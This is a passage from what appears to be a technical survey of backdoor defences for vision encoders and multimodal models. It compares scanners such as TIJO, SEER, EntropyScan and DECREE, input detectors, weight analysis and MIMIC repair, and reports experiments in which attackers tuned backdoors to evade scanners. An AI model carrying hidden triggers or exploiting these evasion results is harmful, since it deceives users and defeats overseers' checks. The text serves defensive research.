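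This doesn't prove that size is irrelevant. Neural Cleanse needs its penalty because its mask can replace the whole picture, while TIJO only adds to the detector's output. TIJO's short search may also already limit the size of the trigger, since the numbers in f start between 0 and 1, and 15 steps of about 0.1 can move each of them by only about 1.5. More steps did improve detection, however, and Sur and colleagues stopped at 15 to save time.

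### What the search recovers

The words-only search recovered the attacker's exact word 95% of the time for backdoors triggered by a word alone, and the joint search recovered it for 75.6% of dual-key models. Many of the wrong words were close to the attacker's, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying". Others had no visible connection to it, such as "nasa" for "stool".

The image half of the trigger is harder to recover in a usable form, because f is a change to the detector's output and can't be stamped on a photograph. Sur and colleagues tried to turn f into a patch by adjusting the patch until the detector's output for the regions around it resembled the output with f added. The table shows how often f and the patch, each combined with the recovered word, activated dual-key backdoors in the network designs where f worked best and worst.

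| Network design | Patch in the attack | Change to detector output | Rebuilt patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient BUTD | Plain | 94% | 24% |
| Efficient BUTD | Tuned | 95% | 27% |
| Large NAS | Plain | 26% | 0% |
| Large NAS | Tuned | 29% | 0% |

Rebuilt patches never exceeded 27% in any design and were usually close to 0%. Some looked like the attacker's tuned patch, but Sur and colleagues attribute this to the detector that both patches had to suit. A low loss is therefore evidence that the second network has a backdoor-like response, but it doesn't give the defender a patch to look for in incoming images.

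### What TIJO needs

TIJO's classifier has to learn from models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The AUCs come from cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on part of a collection and scores the rest, so the test models always resembled the training models. A simple cut-off on the loss was slightly less accurate than the classifier (81.6% against 85.6%), and choosing the best cut-off also required labelled models. Sur and colleagues note that the usual range of the loss differs between network designs. A defender with an unfamiliar design wouldn't know which values are normal for it.

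TIJO also searched for only one trigger word, which suits TrojVQA but may not suit a backdoor that needs a phrase. AMDET, the scanner for text encoders, is less limited by trigger length because it adjusts a list of numbers instead of choosing words. Wang and colleagues found that it detected more than 90% of backdoored models for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. TIJO could presumably search for the text half of the trigger in the same way, but it would no longer recover a readable word.

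Walmer, Sikka and Sur worked on both TrojVQA and TIJO. Sur and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the scanner to future work, so TIJO's AUC of 0.92 applies to backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade it.

### Searching for a trigger and its target text

TIJO can try every answer because the models it scans choose from a fixed list. CLIP has no such list, and an attacker can aim a backdoor at any text. SEER, the scanner by Zhu and colleagues, therefore searches for the target text and the image trigger at the same time. Its joint search differs from TIJO's because SEER assumes that the whole trigger is in the image, and the text it searches for is the attacker's target.

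SEER uses the same mask m and pattern as Neural Cleanse. It represents the target by an embedding T, which it can adjust gradually, and minimises

loss = (1 − S) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖T − T₀‖₂

where S is the average cosine similarity between T and the embeddings of the stamped pictures. The second term keeps the mask small. The third keeps T near its starting point T₀, the average embedding of all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, so that the search stays among embeddings that real text could produce. Starting from a random embedding often left the search stuck.

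After each round, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to T. In one model with a backdoor for "airplane", the word "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first after a single round. In the clean version, the top words kept changing and were mostly unrelated to one another.

The verdict depends on S, through an anomaly index:

index = −ln(1 − S)

A similarity of 0.90 gives an index of 2.3, and 0.95 gives 3.0, the cut-off. The logarithm spreads out values close to 1, where clean and backdoored models differ. Zhu and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored models in each of five settings.

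| Backdoor | Found | Average index, clean | Average index, backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patch, ResNet-101 | 10 of 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| Fixed patch, ViT-B/16 | 10 of 10 | 2.63 | 4.20 |
| Overlay on the whole picture | 10 of 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| Patch in varying places | 8 of 10 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
| BadEncoder | 8 of 10 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

SEER found 46 of the 50 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. It identified the right target text in 45 cases. But Zhu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 after seeing that it separated most of these same models, so the false-alarm rate on new models could be higher. The average score for BadEncoder is also barely above the cut-off.

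SEER found the overlays even though its loss penalises large masks. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it uses mask size only to guide the search, not to decide whether a model is backdoored. SEER also worked on targets that aren't single vocabulary entries. When the target was the phrase "on a table", the top word was "table". A model with eight different triggers and targets still had an index of 4.0, and SEER identified one of the eight targets.

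A SEER scan took less than ten minutes and used 5,000 unlabelled pictures. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Neural Cleanse would need about 20 days to try every entry in the vocabulary. They didn't test SEER against attackers who try to evade it.

*InverTune*, the repair method for CLIP, settles on a target text first, so it only has to search for a small trigger that makes the model match images more closely to that text and less closely to other classes.

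### Models that write their answers

A model such as LLaVA-1.5 can produce any text, so a scanner can't repeat TIJO's search for every possible answer. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first scanner for such models. It compares how the suspect model and an official clean version distribute their attention over ordinary pictures, without searching for a trigger or a target.

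Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. EntropyScan takes the weights that the latest token gives to the parts of the picture, in the first layer of the language model, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then measures how evenly they are spread:

entropy = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share that goes to part j. With four parts and equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. If one part gets 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Ge and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts this value even on pictures without a trigger, and that the shift is usually clearest in the first layer.

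The scanner calculates the entropy for 200 clean pictures in both the suspect model and a clean one. It measures how far each value lies from the clean model's typical value, then calculates the probability that a random picture has a larger deviation in the suspect model than in the clean one. If that probability is at least 0.8, it flags the suspect model. This probability is an AUC, but it compares pictures within one scan, so it isn't comparable with TIJO's AUC of 0.92, which is calculated across models.

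The test used 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, built from LLaVA-1.5 and a smaller model called Otter. EntropyScan found about 97% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones, taking four to five seconds per model. The clean models had gone through the same fine-tuning on unpoisoned versions of the same data, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the detections. But a customer's model might have had quite different training, on medical scans for instance, and that could also change how it distributes attention.

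All the missed models had backdoors from Shadowcast, an attack that makes faint changes to images. In a separate test, Ge and colleagues varied how much of the training data Shadowcast poisoned.

| Share of data poisoned | ASR | Average comparison score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 5.71% | 94.5% | 1.000 |

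On average, the weakest backdoors fell below the cut-off of 0.8. Ge and colleagues point out that the scanner does best on the most effective backdoors. That is somewhat reassuring, but a backdoor that works one time in five could still do harm.

They also trained backdoored models to hide the change in attention, which lowered the score from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack success rate from 80.9% to 70.3%. They take this as a sign of resilience, but the evidence is weak because 0.813 is barely above the cut-off and the attack still worked most of the time.

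These tests provide little evidence about triggers split between picture and text. One of the attacks, VL-Trojan, puts triggers in both, and EntropyScan found every model that had it. But a much simpler method based on clustering also found them all, which suggests that these backdoors were easy to find. The experiments also didn't check whether either half of the trigger worked alone. The *BackdoorVLM* experiments showed that split triggers work in generative models, but the tests of TIJO and SEER didn't include any generative models.

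Newer models would remove one of TIJO's difficulties. They have no detector that might leave out the patch, and a scanner can follow the gradient from the answer back to the pixels. The scanner would still need a way to choose the target. BAIT, which looks for target text that a model continues too readily, is one possibility, but its tests used text-only language models. Reese and colleagues found that detection methods often failed when moved from one kind of model to another, and that adapting them took significant work.

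## When do scanners miss a backdoor or flag a clean model?

A scanner can also fail on the kind of model it was designed for. To search for a backdoor, its designers have to assume something about it, such as the size of the trigger, how often it works, or how it changes the input. The scanner may miss a backdoor that breaks one of these assumptions, and it may flag a clean model that happens to satisfy them.

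### Triggers that cover the whole picture

DECREE flags an encoder if the smallest trigger it can recover has a size ratio below 0.1. Feng and colleagues report a ratio of about 0.23 for CTRL, whose trigger is a faint change to the whole picture, so DECREE misses it. That ratio corresponds to replacing about 69% of the picture, and a change that large can make embeddings alike in a clean encoder too.

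Feng and colleagues put the miss down to the way the trigger spreads over the picture, since they designed DECREE for patches. That may be only part of the reason. Suppose a trigger shifts every pixel by 3% of the brightness range. On a mid-grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, DECREE could imitate it with a black and white pattern and a mask value of 0.06 at each pixel. The mask values would add up to about 61, and the ratio would be

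61 / 3,072 ≈ 0.02

which is far below the cut-off. A faint trigger therefore isn't always a large one by DECREE's measure.

DECREE's requirement that average similarity exceed 0.99 may matter as much. CTRL mixes triggered pictures in with real members of the target class. Because those members differ from one another, even the attacker's own trigger might not meet the requirement. SSL-Cleanse has no such requirement and found most of the encoders with CTRL's backdoor. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because SSL-Cleanse also measures trigger size differently.

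In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues write that inversion relies on the trigger being consistent and small in the network's feature space, rather than in pixels, and that complex triggers may not have either property.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

DECREE's ratio for SSL-Backdoor was also about 0.23, although that attack uses an ordinary patch. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the attack's low attack success rate (ASR), which was below 10% on their encoders. They had designed DECREE for backdoors that work more than 99% of the time. DECREE did catch CorruptEncoder, a stronger attack that also uses a patch, with a ratio of about 0.08.

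Weak backdoors may not explain every miss, however. Zheng and colleagues also found DECREE unreliable on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, and these backdoors worked at least 32% of the time in their repair tests. If DECREE misses encoders like those, it misses some backdoors that work often enough to matter.

Even a weak backdoor can be useful to an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who can expose the model to the trigger many times, and of a model with many users. If a trigger works on 10% of pictures and the attacker tries 20 different ones, the chance of at least one success is

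1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

provided the attempts are independent. Reese and colleagues also suspect that the signs detectors look for are fainter in such models.

We can learn little from published scores about when scanners fail, because the people who build test sets usually leave out weak backdoors. TrojAI's language-model round included a backdoored model only if every trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The perfect AUCs from that round therefore apply only to strong backdoors. That threshold reasonably excludes failed attacks, but it also excludes many backdoors that could do harm.

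### Targets that are spread out

DECREE works best when the backdoor sends every triggered picture to one point in the embedding space. Suppose a trigger instead sends half the pictures to one point and half to another, and the two points have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Half of all pairs then have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.9, so the average is 0.95. This is below the 0.99 the search requires, so the search has to enlarge the trigger until it brings the two groups together.

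Caption targets have a milder form of this problem. DECREE detected only 9 of the 12 encoders whose target was captions about the digit "one". The search itself still worked on the three it missed. Feng and colleagues report an AUC of 1.000 for CLIP encoders considered alone, so even those three had smaller recovered triggers than every clean encoder.

Reese and colleagues mention a related difficulty, which is that inversion can struggle when several triggers share one target.

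An attacker could also train an encoder to spread the triggered pictures out while still aiming them at the target. Feng and colleagues tested this, and the table gives averages over ten encoders for each level of emphasis on evasion.

| Emphasis on evasion | Clean accuracy | ASR | DECREE's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.22% | 99.73% | 0.056 |
| Low | 72.95% | 93.60% | 0.084 |
| Medium | 72.48% | 69.90% | 0.140 |
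| High | 72.08% | 31.00% | 0.276 |

On average, encoders escaped detection by DECREE only once the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen from 99.73% to 69.90%. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is quite difficult to evade DECREE and keep a high ASR. The two aims conflict because pictures that all lie close to the target must also lie close to one another.

The trade-off is real but less severe than it appears from those two figures. If the ratio rises steadily between the low and medium levels, it would cross 0.1 at an ASR of about 87%. A backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous. The experiment also covers only one network design, one target and one way of evading the scanner.

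Jin and colleagues later reported backdoors that stay dormant until clean fine-tuning activates them. Of ten affected encoders, five scanned before fine-tuning and five after, DECREE flagged none and Neural Cleanse flagged one. The attack success rate after fine-tuning averaged about 87%, so DECREE's misses included strong backdoors that were already active. CLIP-Inspector, designed for faint triggers, flagged all five CLIP models in the study. This suggests that the choice of scanner mattered as well as the dormancy.

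### Unexpected types of trigger

A defender can often find a scanner that suits a particular type of trigger, but must know which type to expect. Cheng and colleagues found Neural Cleanse unreliable on warping and photo filters. The same tests covered other scanners, including ABS, which has separate settings for patches and filters. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warping |
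| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

ABS's filter setting did well on the Nashville filter but not on the Toaster filter. Cheng and colleagues explain that the setting treats a filter as a linear change to the colours, which is accurate for Nashville but not for every filter.

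Many developers deal with this by running a separate search for each type and flagging the model if any of them succeeds. This adds to the false alarms. If each of five searches wrongly flagged 5% of clean models and their errors were independent, together they would flag

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of clean models. The developers also need to know the types in advance, and in TrojAI they did. The difference this made was large. In one round, the standard version of ABS found 28 of 276 models with patch backdoors, while a version customised to the published details found 211. The customised search could assume, for instance, that every patch had a single colour, because the rules said so. False alarms barely changed, from 11 to 14 of 552 clean models.

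BEAGLE is designed to extract such details from attacks already detected. It takes about ten triggered pictures per model and separates each into a clean picture and a trigger. It then summarises what the triggers have in common and restricts a scanner's search to match. For TrojAI's patches, the recovered triggers averaged about 1,317 pixels, and the resulting scanner penalises candidates outside roughly 1,033 to 1,600 pixels.

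Cheng and colleagues also tested ABS on seven harder types of trigger in CIFAR-10 classifiers, including reflections, warping and faint noise. ABS alone missed 145 of 210 backdoored models, but only 19 with BEAGLE's help. BEAGLE had five example models for each of the seven types, so these results don't apply to the first use of a new type of trigger.

A 2024 competition gives rough evidence on whether a trigger's type matters more than its strength. Reese and colleagues describe an entry called FEUD, which searches for a trigger, describes it in words, and uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly. All the triggers were in one ImageNet classifier. The organisers showed the redrawn triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. These are the averages for the twelve triggers the competitors knew about, four of each type.

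| Type of trigger | Average ASR | Recognised by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 94.8% | 59% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | 94.0% | 13% |
| Ordinary object, such as a fork | 37.4% | 63% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the style triggers were effectively unrecognisable, although they worked as reliably as the patches. The object triggers worked much less often, yet people easily recognised three of the four. In this small test, recognition depended more on the type of trigger than on its strength. Whether people can recognise a trigger isn't the same as whether a scanner flags the model, but the result suggests that a weak backdoor can be found when the search suits it.

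### Triggers that have to be exact

Inversion improves a candidate trigger in small steps, so a rough copy of the real trigger must already have some effect. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that inversion works well because existing backdoors respond gradually to inputs near their triggers, but that a backdoor can succeed without responding this way.

Scanners have a similar problem with models that locate objects in pictures. According to Reese and colleagues, some backdoors in these models respond only to a specific pattern, and a search that can't reconstruct the pattern precisely misses the backdoor. In many cases, the best trigger their search recovered worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Clean models of this kind can also have adversarial patches that work more than 50% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a partly recovered trigger from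 a weakness in a clean model.

The scanner ODSCAN uses a second measurement, the model's confidence about the objects it mislabels. It also searches only for compact shapes that an attacker could attach to a real object. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence check, since ODSCAN also differs in how it searches.

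### Clean models with triggers of their own

Small, reliable triggers are common in clean models. Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models that people had put online. They looked for natural counterparts of 20 known types of planted backdoor and found 315, with at least one in every model.

Some natural backdoors, which nobody planted, were easier to exploit than planted ones. In one ImageNet classifier, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to give about 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures the same label. A planted patch in a comparable example covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews.

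Neural Cleanse can flag a clean model by mistake, because one small natural trigger can also make a label an outlier. Trigger size alone would also have ranked the clean ImageNet classifier as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural Trojans. Tao and colleagues present this as a shortcoming, because an attacker can exploit a natural Trojan without touching the model. But the misses help a defender who only wants to detect tampering, because each extra detection would have been a false alarm. A scanner that searches for more types of trigger should catch more planted backdoors, but it will also find more natural ones.

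TrojAI's testers picked out clean models that at least half of the competing teams had judged to be backdoored, and treated them as candidates for natural weaknesses. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds. Reese and colleagues stress that they had not confirmed a weakness in these models, and a detector may also misjudge a model because it has seen few like it.

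In several rounds, the candidates had received more training to resist adversarial examples than the other clean models, even though the testers had used such training partly to prevent false alarms. In one text round, half of the candidates had learned from the same collection of product reviews, out of 11 possible collections. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same features caused no trouble.

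The same problem appears in models that answer questions about images. TIJO gave near-zero losses for some clean models, and Sur and colleagues found that this happened more often in three of the ten network designs. TIJO's recovered triggers also worked best on real backdoors in one of those three, Efficient BUTD, so perhaps its answers are just easy to steer.

Such a low loss doesn't prove that a clean model has a weakness anyone could use, because an attacker would still need a real patch with the same effect on the detector's output.

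### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

Some scanners add a test to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. K-Arm checks whether a trigger works in only one direction, and AMDET checks for a smooth loss. These tests rely on typical differences, so they will misjudge a natural trigger that works in only one direction or a planted one with an irregular loss. Reese and colleagues list triggers that resemble ordinary patterns in the data among the cases where inversion works poorly, and these tests are least likely to distinguish such triggers from natural ones.

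Narrowing the search can also reduce false alarms. Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on TrojAI models with and without BEAGLE's restrictions.

| Round and version | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 2, Neural Cleanse | 85 of 92 | 85 of 552 |
| Round 2, with BEAGLE | 76 of 92 | 21 of 552 |
| Round 3, Neural Cleanse | 85 of 89 | 86 of 504 |
| Round 3, with BEAGLE | 78 of 89 | 19 of 504 |

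The restrictions removed about three-quarters of the false alarms but caused the scanner to miss nine more backdoors in round 2 and seven more in round 3. This is probably a good trade-off for a company that can't investigate dozens of alarms, but it is less attractive if a single missed backdoor would be a disaster.

A defender who mainly wants a safe model can sometimes retrain it without finding out whether a trigger is natural or planted. Tao and colleagues found that retraining a model against the triggers they recovered removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Retraining doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a supplier is dishonest.

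### What a negative scan is worth

When the scanner suits the backdoor, a negative result can be good evidence that a model is clean. In round 2 of the table above, 92 of the 644 models, or 14%, had backdoors. Neural Cleanse flagged some of the models, and 50% of those had backdoors, compared with 7 of the 474 it passed, or about 1.5%. A negative result was therefore at least as informative as a positive one. But every backdoor in that test used a patch that worked on all classes, which is the type Neural Cleanse handles best.

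A user who downloads a model doesn't know whether any backdoor in it is of a type the scanner can find. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 20,000 models have backdoors. Half of the backdoors are of the type the scanner looks for, and it finds 90% of those. It flags models with other types of backdoor 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags clean models.

| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
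| Backdoor of the expected type (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Backdoor of another type (100) | 5 | 95 |
| Clean (19,800) | 990 | 18,810 |

Before the scan, a given model had a 1% chance of having a backdoor. That chance rises to 95/1,085, or about 8.8%, if the scanner flags the model, and falls to 105/18,915, or about 0.56%, if the model passes. Passing the scan therefore cuts the risk by less than half.

The flagged model is still probably clean, but its owner can investigate the trigger the scanner recovered. She can stamp it on new pictures, check whether it also works on another copy of the model, or ask the supplier for an explanation. If a model passes, she has no trigger to test. Repeating the scan with more pictures or more time won't help much either, because 95 of the 105 missed backdoors are of types the scanner doesn't look for.

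The risk that a model that passed has a backdoor depends heavily on what share of the backdoors are of the expected type. If all 200 were, the risk would fall to 20/18,830, or about 0.1%. An attacker who knows which scanners people use can lower that share. If none of the 200 were of the expected type, 190 of them would pass along with 18,810 clean models, and the risk would be 190/19,000, or 1%, the same as before the scan.

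## What can be done without recovering the trigger?

A model that passes a scan may still have a backdoor. Without knowing the trigger, a defender can still check inputs during use, search the weights for traces of tampering, or repair the model as a precaution.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

When a backdoored encoder receives a picture of a cat with the trigger, it may produce an embedding that belongs to an airplane. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) detects this mismatch by training a decoder, a network that rebuilds the input from its embedding and a few visible patches of the original. For an ordinary picture, the embedding and the patches agree, so the result looks like the input. For the triggered cat, the embedding indicates an airplane while the patches show fur, so the result looks much less like the input.

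DeDe hides 90% of each picture while training the decoder and 99% when checking inputs, so the reconstruction depends mostly on the embedding. It flags a picture if the reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. The decoder needs unlabelled pictures to learn from, but they can come from a different dataset, and a few (less than 1%) can contain the trigger.

DeDe makes no assumption about the trigger's size and, unlike DECREE, doesn't require the embeddings of triggered pictures to gather at one point. It does assume that the decoder can rebuild unfamiliar clean pictures well enough for a mismatch on a triggered picture to stand out.

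Hou and colleagues measured an AUC of at least 0.98 for three attacks with patch triggers, 0.93 for BadCLIP and 0.91 for CTRL. These AUCs are computed over pictures, not models. Discarding the flagged pictures cut the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 95% to below 5% for every attack except BadCLIP, which still succeeded 30.5% of the time.

A user would probably get somewhat worse results. For the CTRL attack, the experimenters hid less of each picture and added embeddings of random noise to the training data. A defender who didn't know the attack couldn't have chosen these adjustments. The detection and false-alarm rates also add up to about 100% in nearly every test, which happens when the threshold makes the miss rate equal the false-alarm rate. Finding such a threshold requires pictures already labelled as clean or triggered.

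*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) uses no clean pictures. It only sends pictures to the encoder and receives embeddings, so it also works on an encoder offered through an online service.

TrojanDec slides a square mask across the picture and compares the embedding of each masked version with that of the original. A 15 × 15 mask that moves one pixel at a time has 18 × 18 = 324 positions in a 32 × 32 picture. If the picture contains a trigger, masks that miss it mostly leave the similarity above 0.9, while masks that cover at least a quarter of it usually bring the similarity below 0.7. The similarities therefore form two clusters, whereas those of a clean picture form one. TrojanDec uses a statistical test to determine whether one cluster or two fits the similarities better.

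TrojanDec repairs a flagged picture by taking the masked version whose embedding differs most from the original's, because that mask probably covers the trigger. It then fills in the masked area with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

In tests with BadEncoder on small encoders, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered pictures and flagged at most 1.1% of clean ones. On backdoored versions of CLIP, it missed up to 1.2% of triggered pictures and flagged up to 1.7% of clean ones. Repairing the flagged pictures in the CLIP tests reduced the attack success rate from at least 97% to below 4%.

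These good results depend on the trigger being a patch that a mask can cover. Liu and colleagues also tried a trigger blended into the whole picture, but planting it in an encoder reduced the encoder's accuracy and often produced a weak backdoor, so the test shows little about how TrojanDec would handle a successful backdoor of this kind. The repair step also requires the defender to trust another downloaded model, the diffusion model.

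*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into 256 squares, masks them one at a time in random order until three-quarters of the picture is hidden, and records the embedding after each step. The embedding of a clean picture changes gradually. If the picture contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first, because the encoder is responding almost entirely to the trigger. The embedding jumps once the mask has hidden enough of the trigger to disable it.

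To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS averages the cosine distances (1 minus the similarity) between the first five embeddings and multiplies the average by a scaling factor to get a radius. It then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of each other. Suppose the factor is 5 and the average distance for a triggered picture is 0.002. The radius is then 0.01, so a later jump of 0.2 splits the sequence into two groups and BackdoorIDS flags the picture. For a clean picture with an average distance of 0.02, the radius is 0.1, so embeddings that move in steps of about 0.02 stay in one group.

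The growing mask can also disable triggers that cover the whole image, and the method needs no other data. But it assumes that the trigger stops working suddenly and that the first few embeddings show how much variation is normal. The scaling factor was 5 for small networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

Huang and colleagues also retested DeDe with a decoder trained on pictures from a different dataset. The next table compares their results with those from DeDe's original test under the same condition. It shows the share of triggered pictures found and, in brackets, the share of clean pictures flagged. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder that places triggered pictures among real members of the target class. BadVision is Liu and Zhang's attack on the vision encoders of models that describe pictures.

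| Attack | DeDe, original test | DeDe, retest | BackdoorIDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | 97.2% (2.8%) | 89.0% (18.5%) | 95.8% (17.4%) |
| DRUPE | 92.1% (7.9%) | 69.9% (20.9%) | 82.8% (19.2%) |
| BadCLIP | 72.1% (27.9%) | 55.1–70.2% (25.3–28.0%) | 93.1–95.8% (25.8–28.4%) |
| BadVision | not tested | 7.0% (29.7%) | 97.0% (23.8%) |

On BadVision, DeDe flagged clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues think the photographs were too complicated for the decoder to rebuild. The retest suggests that DeDe's accuracy depends heavily on the setting. It doesn't refute the original figures, because Huang and colleagues used different pictures and networks and were promoting a rival method.

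BackdoorIDS wrongly flagged between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean pictures, and treating those as errors lowered classification accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points. Where triggered pictures are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false. With a larger scaling factor, it raised considerably fewer false alarms and missed only slightly more triggers, but a defender has to choose the factor without a triggered picture to test it on. TrojanDec's false-alarm rate on CLIP was far lower. The two methods were tested on different attacks and pictures, but part of the difference may arise because BackdoorIDS also covers triggers that aren't patches.

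### Looking for traces in the weights

An attacker can keep the trigger secret but has to store the response to it in the weights. In an ordinary classifier, a natural place to look is the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class and multiplies its input features by each row to produce the class scores. If a trigger works on every kind of picture, the target class has to score highest for a much wider range of features than any other class. In most common designs these features can't be negative, so training achieves this by raising many of the weights in the target class's row.

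*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) tests for this by averaging the weights in each row and calculating

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose five classes have averages of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.040. Then Q is 0.025/0.030, or about 0.83, so the gap between the highest average and the next makes up most of the range. Published tables give the confidence with which a value of Q marks an outlier. The test needs no pictures and identifies the suspected target. Reese and colleagues add that the natural variation between rows depends on the network and the dataset, so a threshold set using known clean and backdoored models works better.

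If this explanation is right, a backdoored encoder should lack the signature, because it has no row of weights for "truck". A user can add one by training a linear probe, but she trains it on clean pictures after the attacker has finished, so nothing in that training raises the target's weights to accommodate triggered pictures. The backdoor is in how the encoder computes the features that the probe receives.

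Other forms of weight analysis summarise the weights of every layer with numbers such as means, extremes and singular values (which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions). A classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these summaries to classify the suspect model. This method requires no assumption about the trigger's size, shape or location, but it does assume that the suspect model resembles the training examples and that any backdoor changed its weights in a similar way.

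Where TrojAI supplied such examples, the method often worked very well. One team's detector had an AUC of 0.99 on two rounds of malware classifiers and one round of reinforcement learning models, and 0.95 on a round of text models. But its AUC was only 0.75 on a round of object detectors, where trigger inversion reached 0.93. On the TrojVQA models, weight analysis had been barely better than guessing.

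A simpler detector uses a model's weights as features and compares them position by position. But neurons in a layer can change places without affecting the output, so two models trained from different random starting weights may store the same thing in different positions. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a network that recognises traffic signs. Tampering is easier to find when a model's starting point is known, because the positions of its weights are then informative. For models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, sorting discarded this information and made detection worse, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 in one case.

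Large models are harder to check this way because they can spread a backdoor over more weights. Suppose a backdoor has to change a set of weights by 10 in total, and each weight normally varies by about 0.02 between clean models. If the change is spread over 100 weights, each moves by 0.1, or five times its normal variation, but if it is spread over a million, each moves by only 0.00001. Adding up the weights doesn't help, because the sum of a million such weights varies randomly by about 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20, twice the size of the change.

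One team that built detectors for TrojAI saw detection accuracy fall as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues warn that model size may not be the only cause. A larger model also yields more features, so the detector needs more example models to learn from, and backdoors show more clearly in some network designs than in others. Overall, they conclude that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

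Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, it gives the defender only a score, with no trigger to test or show to the supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and then running trigger inversion on the models it flags.

### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

A defender can also try to copy the useful parts of a suspect encoder into a new one. MIMIC, by Han and colleagues, starts with a network of the same design but random weights and trains it by distillation, in which the new network (the "student") learns to imitate the old one (the "teacher") on clean pictures. The student can learn the backdoor even though clean pictures don't activate it. When Han and colleagues trained a student only to match the teacher's embeddings and to do the usual contrastive exercise, it had an ASR of 69%.

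MIMIC therefore also makes the student's layers respond to the same regions of each picture as the teacher's layers. It decides how much each layer should count using mutual information,

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where H(X) measures the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Z) the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If Z reveals the result X of a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if Z is unrelated to the coin it is 0. Here X is a layer's output and Z is the teacher's final embedding. Layers that share more information with the embedding get more weight.

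Han and colleagues interpret this as locating the encoder's benign knowledge, but their argument for it is weak. They prove that the mutual information never falls from one layer to the next, which is true of any network whose layers form a simple chain, with or without a backdoor. They also found that the mutual information stays negligible for triggered pictures. This is to be expected if the encoder gives all of those pictures nearly the same embedding, because a constant embedding can't carry information about anything. In practice, MIMIC gives the later layers more weight, and its value depends on how well it performs.

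The defender needs a set of clean pictures 4% the size of the pretraining data, which is 2,000 pictures here. The table gives averages over six combinations of pretraining data and downstream task.

| Repair | ASR, BadEncoder | Accuracy, BadEncoder | ASR, SSL-Backdoor | Accuracy, SSL-Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.7% | 76.3% | 50.7% | 72.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 17.5% | 68.2% | 16.9% | 70.4% |
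| Using DECREE's recovered trigger | 78.1% | 68.7% | 14.7% | 65.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.1% | 76.8% | 9.8% | 74.5% |

The attack success rates that remain after MIMIC are close to what a clean classifier would show. DECREE's triggers were good enough to detect BadEncoder but of little use for removing it. MIMIC can be used without knowing the trigger or the target. It assumes that the clean images cover everything the encoder should still be able to do, and that matching the layers' responses won't transfer the backdoor too. All the triggers in the main test were white squares, so the results don't show how well MIMIC works against other types.

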